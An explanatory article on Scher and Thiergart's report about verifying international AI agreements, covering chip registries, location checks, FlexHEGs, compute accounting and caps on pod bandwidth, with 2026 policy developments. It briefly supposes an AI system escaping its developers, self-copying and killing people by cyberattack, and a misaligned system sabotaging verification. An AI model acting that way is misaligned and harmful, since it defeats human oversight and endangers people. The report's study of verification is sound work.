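# Scher and Thiergart's report on verifying international agreements about AI development

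## What the report asks and how it rates methods

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, surveys ways states could check whether other states are keeping an agreement that limits AI development. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Thiergart led the research and supplied the initial ideas, and Scher did most of the analysis and the writing. MIRI's web page for the report (Scher 2024) lists Scher as the author and is dated 27 November 2024. A version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025, and MIRI published a plain-language account, the *Summary*, in March 2026.

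In that summary, MIRI repeats its view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Scher and Thiergart present their report as their own opinion, not MIRI's. Their case for verification requires only that governments come to think the risks grave enough for a treaty and distrust each other enough to want proof of compliance.

Developers train an AI model by using specialized chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation, and developers then refine the result in post-training. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can do this without repeating the training. Compute means either the chips or the amount of arithmetic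 they perform, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But MIRI points out that most chips that run models can also train them. A government may declare that a data center is only serving users, and the chips themselves won't show whether that is true.

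### A state that means to cheat

Scher and Thiergart suggest that readers keep asking how the governments of the United States and China would each verify that the other is following a bilateral agreement on AI development. The suspected cheat is therefore a government, which may spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on defeating the checks. It also has physical access to its own chips, so its engineers can open and tamper with them. Scher and Thiergart measure the cheat's skill against OC5, the top category of attacker in a study of model-weight security by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. An OC5 operation is roughly comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

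A modest obstacle achieves little against such an opponent. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A run of 100 days would then take over 27 years. By comparison, they expect that a state could tolerate making training 20 percent less efficient to disguise it as inference, which would extend the same run to about 120 days. They also warn against inferring a state's limits from what companies do, since companies may avoid a method only because it costs somewhat more. They add that weaker measures can still be useful when a verifier combines several.

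Some of the methods require the monitored state's participation but do not assume it is telling the truth. The state makes a claim about its chips or models and grants enough access for others to test the claim. The report is concerned with secret violations. Scher and Thiergart leave out enforcement, meaning what the other parties should do after catching a violation, along with benefit sharing and the terms of withdrawal. Omitting enforcement leaves a large gap for anyone designing a treaty, since a state that expects no consequences has little reason to fear detection.

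Scher and Thiergart's most generous assumption is that the world's major powers share political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Verification would still be needed, because the gains from more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on everybody. Each state may therefore be tempted to race ahead even if all would prefer that nobody did. Scher and Thiergart also allow that no international deal may be needed in the short term if the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. It could then use domestic law to control frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems.

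An appendix describes scenarios in which the political will for an agreement might arise. In one, set in the late 2020s, an AI system escapes its developers, copies itself onto rented servers and kills hundreds of people through a cyberattack on infrastructure. The United States and China then agree to restrict the size of new training runs. In another, an American company automates almost all remote work in early 2026, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips in that scenario, so most of the monitoring applies to it. Scher and Thiergart consider these scenarios plausible but do not present them as their main predictions.

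### Three goals chosen as illustrations

Scher and Thiergart organize their survey around three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verifying that evaluations of a model (tests of what it can do) are authentic. They chose these goals because earlier research had addressed them and because they are suited to verification. They do not claim that a treaty should prioritize these goals over others.

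There is a practical reason for each. The verifier can't do many other checks without knowing where the chips are. The size of a training run is a rough proxy for danger and is far easier to discuss than danger itself. The European Union's AI Act and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 both used compute thresholds. Both also included outside evaluations, which had been prominent at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among AI scientists.

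Scher and Thiergart expect the proxy to become less reliable, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, and because serious danger may come from post-training or from running existing models. They name some more ambitious goals: requiring every frontier project to follow a safety case (a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe), having inspectors establish that a data center is doing nothing dangerous of any kind, or stopping frontier development worldwide until the understanding of AI safety is much more mature. They mostly leave these aside because the field does not yet know how to tell dangerous future AI development from safe development.

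### Access in place of technology

Most of the methods in the survey were not ready for use in 2024, and many were only ideas. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because states can make up for less advanced technology by letting inspectors see more.

A FlexHEG, a secure processor sealed in with an AI chip, would monitor what the chip is doing without exposing its secrets, but it needs years of development. Letting foreign inspectors read the code, including model weights and designs, needs no comparable research but exposes those secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that in some of the futures that would call for a treaty, they would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Physical inspections can likewise replace chips that report their own location.

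The political demands of an agreement depend on when it is signed. States that build verification technology beforehand could later verify each other remotely, or at least without seeing much. If they wait for a crisis, they will have to let inspectors into their most sensitive buildings when they trust each other least. Scher and Thiergart therefore urge governments to start early. They estimate that a national government that prioritized the work could have minimal versions of many mechanisms in months and more robust ones in a few years.

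### What High, Medium and Low mean

The report's tables contain 114 entries, a few of them repeated. Most have a feasibility rating and an estimate of the time needed to design and implement the method. A high rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle and that "the world basically knows how to do this". A medium rating means that some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could likely accomplish it in a year. A low rating means that the method is very difficult technically or particularly intractable politically.

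All the estimates assume the political will described above. Research and development takes up most of the estimated time, because Scher and Thiergart assume that implementation would be easy once the will and the technology exist, even though it might require thousands of people. They call these assumptions very optimistic. They also describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

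The scale is defined to measure how hard a method is to build, so a method's rating can be a poor guide to how well it would resist cheating.

| Method | Rating | Time | Scher and Thiergart's comment on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report their own evaluation results | High | Under 1 year | Gives very little confidence on its own |
| Judging a workload by the number of chips it uses | Low | Under 1 year | A state could split a large job into small ones |
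| Judging a workload by the numerical precision of its arithmetic | Low | Under 1 year | Unlikely to separate training from inference reliably |
| Blocking operations needed for training | Low | 2–15 years | May be impossible |
| Training models not to help violate treaties | Medium | "1–100?" years | Difficulty depends heavily on how capable the AI is |

Self-reported evaluations are rated High, the best rating on the scale, because a developer can publish its own test results immediately, but nothing prevents it from inventing them. A hostile state could therefore defeat some of the methods rated High by making a false statement.

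The ratings also don't always follow their definitions. Counting the chips in a workload and checking numerical precision would each take less than a year, and neither looks highly contentious politically. Scher and Thiergart seem to have rated them lower because they are weak methods. They rate code review by inspectors Medium and estimate one to two years, although the accompanying note calls it not particularly difficult technically. The Low rating covers both political and technical obstacles, so a government can't tell from the label alone which kind it would need to address.

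The report also gives each method only one rating, whatever the level of trust between the parties, even though the right rating can depend on the adversary. Scher and Thiergart write that chips usable only for inference become substantially more feasible if the cheating party is less capable than a state, yet the table has a single entry for making them. They leave sorting methods by the type of adversary each could withstand to future work. Aarne and colleagues had already done this for some mechanisms built into chips.

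### Would verification survive highly capable AI?

Even the state adversary is defined by present-day capabilities. In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart consider what happens if AI systems begin to speed up research, including AI research. Ambitious international coordination may come only after that point, when AI systems are already as effective as human experts across many tasks. Today's most dangerous attacker is defined as an operation of 1,000 people. Such operations would then be commonplace, and a top-priority state operation might deploy something like 100,000 AIs at or above expert level.

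Several protections could fail under that pressure. Safeguards built into chips are slow to replace once someone finds a flaw. Cryptography that experts trust may break. A superintelligent system might find a new way to manufacture advanced chips, which would bypass any monitoring of the existing supply chain.

Defenders could also use AI to update some mechanisms and improve methods such as model evaluations. But a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might sabotage the regime it was supposed to protect. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a world with superintelligent AI will need new mechanisms and that trying to design them now is probably futile. Their methods are therefore for use before superintelligent AI exists, and a treaty that relied on them would have to prevent its development or replace the treaty's safeguards in time.

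### Two neighboring surveys

Wasil and colleagues addressed part of this topic in August 2024. They describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, and group them by whose consent the verifier needs. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspected state's permission. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers require that state's consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips require agreement on how manufacturers build the hardware.

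For each method, Scher and Thiergart also give a historical precedent and a way to evade it. For instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite imagery to assess what states declare about their nuclear activities, and a state could hide a data center's electricity use by placing the data center inside a power plant. These examples provide some of the information that a rating of High or Medium leaves out, but one evasion technique per method is only a start on testing robustness.

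*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a later and larger study, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. It still found that verifying rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One of its schemes needs narrow-purpose verification hardware installed in data centers, plus a jointly verified facility for computations that keep each side's secrets. The finding agrees fairly well with the earlier estimate of a few years for robust mechanisms, and it is reassuring that the harsher assumptions did not overturn that estimate. However, the confirmation is not fully independent, because Scher is one of the study's 27 authors, and the "serious effort" it assumes amounts to political will.

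### Political will in the autumn of 2026

Recent talks between the two governments Scher and Thiergart ask about give some indication of that will. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, where Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The meeting produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. It did lead to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

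Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge also falls outside the subject of Scher and Thiergart's report, which covers general-purpose frontier systems and sets aside autonomous weapons. Harack and colleagues single out detailed rules on mobile AI devices, in domains such as weapons, because verifying them faces severe political obstacles.

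Neither meeting produced a limit on AI development that inspectors could check. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in other countries, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The world is far from sharing a mood like the one that followed September 11.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. On this view, even perfect verification would not be enough to secure such a deal. Salib concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

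Verification could still help create the political will it depends on. Scher and Thiergart expect effective verification mechanisms to help bring about agreements, and cite a study of the INF Treaty, the Cold War ban on intermediate-range missiles, as precedent. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that the United States and China could cooperate on more risks if each were more confident that the other was honoring its safety commitments.

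## Locating AI chips and keeping track of them

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to find a state's AI chips and keep track of them. The first relies on inspectors, cameras and paperwork, and could start almost at once. The second, using chips that can prove their location, would require fewer visits, but engineers would need at least two years to make the chips secure.

### Declarations, inspections and gates

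First, each state declares how many AI chips it has and which data centers hold them. The verifier records each chip's owner and location in a registry, and owners must report any later sale or move. At this stage, the registry contains only what the state chose to declare.

Inspectors then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. If 1 percent of the chips at a site were missing, such as 1,000 out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the missing chips about 95 percent of the time. This works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can tell a real chip from a fake.

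Smugglers have already tried to fool inspectors with fake servers. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already left. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering, though a government could presumably build more convincing dummies.

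Someone could also remove chips between visits. To prevent this, inspectors would install cameras facing the chips, and both sides would monitor the gates through which all equipment enters and leaves. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their strategic nuclear weapons, set a precedent with its annex on inspections and continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a few data centers to make monitoring simpler. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

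A state could leave chips out of its first declaration, and cameras and gates would not help with those. In 2024 the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking them. They propose looking for undeclared chips with spies, cyber operations and analysis of power grids, and they expect this initial search to be quite difficult.

### Following new chips from the factory

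New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 facilities make the advanced ones. Inspectors could count each factory's output, and companies would document every transfer until the chips reached a registered data center. The verifier could also track the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent secret chip production for years. The stock of untracked chips would then stop growing, and it would matter less as newer chips made up more of the world's computing power.

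Chinese progress in chipmaking equipment could shorten that period. In a September 2026 analysis on the *Compete* page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise found that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share, particularly in ion implanters and deposition equipment. A state that can equip a factory with domestic machines doesn't need imports that would reveal the factory. It would still have to hide a large industrial site and keep its workers quiet.

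### How a reply limits a chip's distance

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay before the reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

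If a chip's reply arrives *t* seconds after a server sends a request, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. The real distance is usually shorter, since signals travel more slowly in optical fiber and network equipment adds delay. Someone cheating can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

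Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which systems keep checking that their neighbors are still present. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, but the checks show only that the systems are together.

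The response-time method can be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But the method works only if the private key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could move the real chip elsewhere and leave a decoy at the declared site, which would keep sending the server valid signatures on time.

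Nvidia's H100, which Scher and Thiergart usually use as their unit, has a private key, but they doubt the key would stay secure if a state had physical possession of the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security system to resist advanced physical attacks. They propose identifying a chip by small differences from manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier records several of these fingerprints before the chip is sold and asks for matching ones later.

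In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent. Tee and Happel say the method needs trials with many more chips, at different temperatures and over the chips' whole lives. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is also a problem for measuring distance. An engineer who made the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough by the formula above to hide more than 4,000 kilometers.

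### FlexHEG

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) would protect the key physically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an AI chip and its memory share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break in, a detection system erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise a state might fear that a rival could disable its chips from abroad.

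The guarantee processor would respond to location checks and have enough control over the AI chip to enforce rules. For example, an international regulator could issue a license for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop working until the regulator renewed the license. The owner could load the license from a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The parties could update the rules later, and the processor would block any return to an older version. Scher and Thiergart note that strong FlexHEGs could make location checks unnecessary, since a regulator could control a chip without knowing where it was.

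According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Only guarantees about a chip's future use require an enclosure that can disable the chip.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a FlexHEG to existing chips or servers would take 1–3 years. They estimate that building one into new AI chips would take 2–5 years, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's computing power. Adding one to existing chips is quicker because the guarantee processor can be much simpler and slower than an AI chip. But engineers would need physical access to each chip, so the verifier would have to find the chips first. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the processor or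 the enclosure.

The access and weaknesses in this table follow from the discussion above, and the ratings and times are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | Access needed | Rating | Years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declarations by owners | High | Under 1 | Owners can leave chips out |
| Inspections of data centers | Entry to declared sites | High | Under 1 | Dummies, and removal between visits |
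| Jointly monitored gates | Permanent presence on site | High | Under 2 | No effect on undeclared sites |
| Inspections of chip factories | Entry to factories | High | Under 1 | Misses chips already sold |
| Location by response time | Network connection to the chip | High | 2–4 | Theft of the private key |
| FlexHEG | Physical access to fit it to existing chips | Medium | 2–5 | Hidden back doors |

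### Why track chips and not data centers?

Without the registry, a verifier who searched for large data centers by their power use could miss chips spread across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A state could divide them among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each and connect the sites through distributed training. Each site would then draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes.

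By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. A state could also generate the power itself, perhaps with a reactor like those on naval ships. Chips were becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, work that took 130 megawatts would take about 50 megawatts two years later.

Searching for data centers would also lead inspectors to many buildings that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run classified government networks. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but rely mainly on chips because few factories make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later proposed a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limited the size of training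 runs and tracked chips to verify the limits.

US export controls show how hard the tracking could be. The research nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, calls the diversion of chips to unauthorized countries indisputable but its volume unknown. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That is roughly the whole world stock that Scher and Thiergart had in mind in 2024, though the two figures may count different kinds of chips.

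China has no duty to help enforce American export controls, but a treaty would require it to open its own records and sites. Chips it had secretly acquired before signing would still be a serious problem. If a hidden group of 5,000 chips matters, a verifier needs a far better estimate of the total than anyone has published.

### Fewer chips for the same result

Smaller groups of chips also come to matter as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that algorithms improve about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,100 in 2024 (10,000 ÷ 3²), which they round to 1,000.

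Extending the example to 2026 gives about 120 chips, but the number depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It would be 625 if they improved twofold each year and 16 if they improved fivefold. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated AI research could speed up this improvement.

A treaty that exempted owners of fewer than 1,000 chips would therefore have covered this run in 2024 and missed it in 2026, even at the threefold rate. The problem is smaller if a treaty concerns only the most capable systems of the day, because the largest owners can use the better algorithms too and may stay ahead. But if a particular level of capability is dangerous in itself, the verifier must keep extending the registry to smaller owners.

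### Will states allow the inspections?

The most serious political objection is that governments refuse this kind of access. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban required on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

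Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections also offered opportunities for espionage, and Daley argues that AI makes this dilemma worse. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, which gives the inspected state more reason to withhold that data.

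Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this together. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

Scher and Thiergart propose using technology to reduce the access that verification requires. For example, a chip that answers location checks might reveal only its general region. Counting chips also exposes much less than reading the code that runs on them. They advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be hardest to negotiate.

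Technology is less help to states that need an agreement soon, since even adding FlexHEGs to existing chips requires giving someone physical access to them. Routine visits to declared data centers may still be easier to accept than the inspections proposed in 1963, because the host knows in advance where the inspectors will go. But a verifier who suspects hidden chips would need to demand a search of an undeclared site, which is closer to what was proposed in 1963.

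### Chip tracking in late 2026

In the United States, the push to track chips has come from export enforcement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department can choose among options that include periodic audits and location checks based on response time. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

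In early December the bill was not yet law, but Congress was considering it for the annual defense act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) would bring the US closer to a registry by requiring companies to notify the government of exports and changes of ownership.

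Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had told him privately that it could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips end up inside servers in opaque facilities.

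CSET's researchers favor response-time checks backed by physical inspections, and expect these to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. But they think policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's significant shortcomings. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective for export enforcement, but note that it reveals little about chips in transit or in storage. They believe the same tools could help monitor an international agreement. But a government with its own laboratories would be a much harder opponent than most smugglers, and neither a software update nor the Chip Security Act's audits would stop it from attacking the private key.

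The hardware that might stop it is less developed. The two FlexHEG papers from 2025 describe designs and technical options, and the fingerprinting test covered 24 chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* on December 1 that the technical tools for verifying a pause in training were not ready to deploy. A treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

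## Showing that known chips are not doing a large training run

The surest way to show that a data center is not training a model is to shut it down. Inspectors can confirm a shutdown by checking the site's power use and backup generators, and Scher and Thiergart rate the method High. But a shutdown also stops permitted work, which may include critical services. David (in Somerville) thinks better verification tools would let data centers turn back on.

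For chips that keep running, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. A data center's operator records every job and the chip time it used. The verifier then checks enough of these records to show that the remaining chip time could not have supported a banned run. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a state's known chips can perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The verifier would have to account for at least 80 percent of that capacity. The calculation has to cover all the state's chips together, because one training run can be distributed across several sites.

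### A gap in the accounts

Chips often do some of their calculations twice. Training uses a model's intermediate results once to produce an output and again to work out how to adjust the weights. Storing those results takes memory, so developers may discard them and recalculate them. A run that theoretically needs 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is half of what the treaty in the example above would allow for a single run. A verifier who sees busy chips and a finished model can't easily tell whether that compute went into repeated calculations or a secret project. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards.

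Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Scher and Thiergart had cited as forthcoming. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They propose, among other things, fitting the chips with power meters and similar sensors and comparing the readings with the declared jobs. If the operator were hiding work, the declared jobs would look unnecessarily slow, the chips would draw more power than those jobs required, or the detailed pattern of the readings would not match those jobs.

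To apply these tests, the verifier needs to know how fast an efficient operator could have done each job. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, because smaller ones could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

### Re-running part of a declared job

An operator could also invent jobs to fill the gaps in its records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check the reported jobs. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. The two sides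 then repeat short stretches of the training, starting from one saved version of the weights, to see whether they arrive at the next.

Sampling reduces how much work the verifier has to re-run. If an operator had invented 10 percent of the stretches in a transcript, 30 chosen at random would include at least one invention about 96 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues point out that an operator may be able to fabricate results that pass a re-run without having done the original work, so the verifier needs further tests. Re-running also leaves the accounting gap open, because it can confirm what a job was but not how many calculations the original chips repeated along the way.

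Scher and Thiergart rate re-running a declared job Medium and estimate 1–5 years. The main difficulty is finding somewhere to do it, because a re-run requires the model's weights and code. They call for a mutually trusted data center, perhaps in a neutral country, that would report only whether the declared job was genuine. Both sides would have to believe that none of its many hardware suppliers had added a back door. Building that trust might take years of collaboration.

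Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that would require less trust in the hardware. The verifier would supply the chips and protect them from tampering, so it could trust the result. The inspected state would control everything that left the building, including data, radio signals and staff. A pass-or-fail verdict is tiny compared with a set of model weights, so a back door in the chips could leak little of value. Someone could still bribe a guard, but a state already runs that risk in its own data centers.

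### Recognizing a job from its power use

Without seeing the code, a verifier could measure a chip's power draw, network traffic or utilization (the share of its maximum speed that it achieves). Training often keeps chips busier than inference does. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training runs at 40 percent utilization and inference at 20 percent, so an operator could disguise the training as inference by slowing it to 20 percent. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which is far short of the 100-fold obstacle Scher and Thiergart want.

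Scher and Thiergart suggest strengthening the method by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would confirm that the chips were running a permitted job, such as inference on a particular model, and record the measurements. Afterwards they would check only whether new measurements matched the recording. A cheater would then have to imitate the measurements of one specific job, which is much harder than keeping them within the general range for inference.

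The inspectors could make their recording while the model answered harmless questions. A chip's power draw should look much the same whether the questions concern sports or cybersecurity, so the state would not have to reveal its sensitive uses. The state would have to readmit the inspectors whenever it introduced a new kind of job. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site for a time, with limited contact with their own country, to prevent leaks.

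Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a similar idea. Kimpson recorded the electric current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a statistical model to the idle and inference periods alone. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with declared inference, the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

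This is encouraging, because nobody tried to fool the classifier in the earlier studies that Scher and Thiergart cite. But false alarms could be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 100,000 chips produced alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, though, and inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run needs many chips at once.

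A more serious concern is that the operator could run training during the first recording. Kimpson found that the monitor can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors with code access could prevent this only if they knew the chips were running the code they were reading, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge could be difficult to establish.

Chips that could only do inference would remove the need for such measurements. Several companies already sell chips specialized for inference, but a blog post describes training on one of them, Amazon's Inferentia. A capable state could also run the operations these chips lack on other chips, or approximate them. Designers would therefore have to make a chip deliberately bad at training, even with future training methods. Scher and Thiergart rate this Medium, at 1–4 years, but say it may prove effectively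 impossible.

### Limiting the traffic between pods

The most detailed proposal in the survey would make ordinary chips poorly suited to large training runs by restricting their connections. An operator would divide a data center into pods of 128 chips. Chips within a pod could exchange data at full speed, but very little data could enter or leave the pod. Inspectors and cameras would check the networking equipment, and nobody would need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if states need verification soon.

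The idea relies on training sending far more data between pods than inference does. In the usual way of training across pods, each pod has its own copy of the model and processes a share of the training data. The pods must then combine their gradients, the adjustments they calculated for every weight in the model. A pod doing inference only has to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The model has 405 billion weights, and its developers did most of its pre-training on pods of 128 H100s. A full set of 16-bit gradients, one per weight, takes up about 810 gigabytes (GB) (they give 812). Each pod sends and receives one set per training step, and a step took 6.2 seconds, so its connection has to carry about 131 GB per second in each direction.

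For inference, Llama's developers reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 could read 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one (2¹⁷ = 131,072). The pod would therefore read 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, about 1.5 million times less than the gradients. Chips in a larger pod may work at a different rate, which Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error.

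A cheater would reduce communication between pods by having each pod take many training steps before it exchanges results with the others, and by compressing what it sends. Scher and Thiergart assume that these methods make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. A pod would then need to exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second. This is enough for text inference but would make even bandwidth-efficient training take about 105 times as long (13.1 MB ÷ 125 KB).

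| Traffic in and out of one pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Training with 100 times less data, 100 times less often | 13.1 MB per second |
| Training after a further 100-fold saving | 131 KB per second |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB per second |
| Text inference | 85 KB per second |

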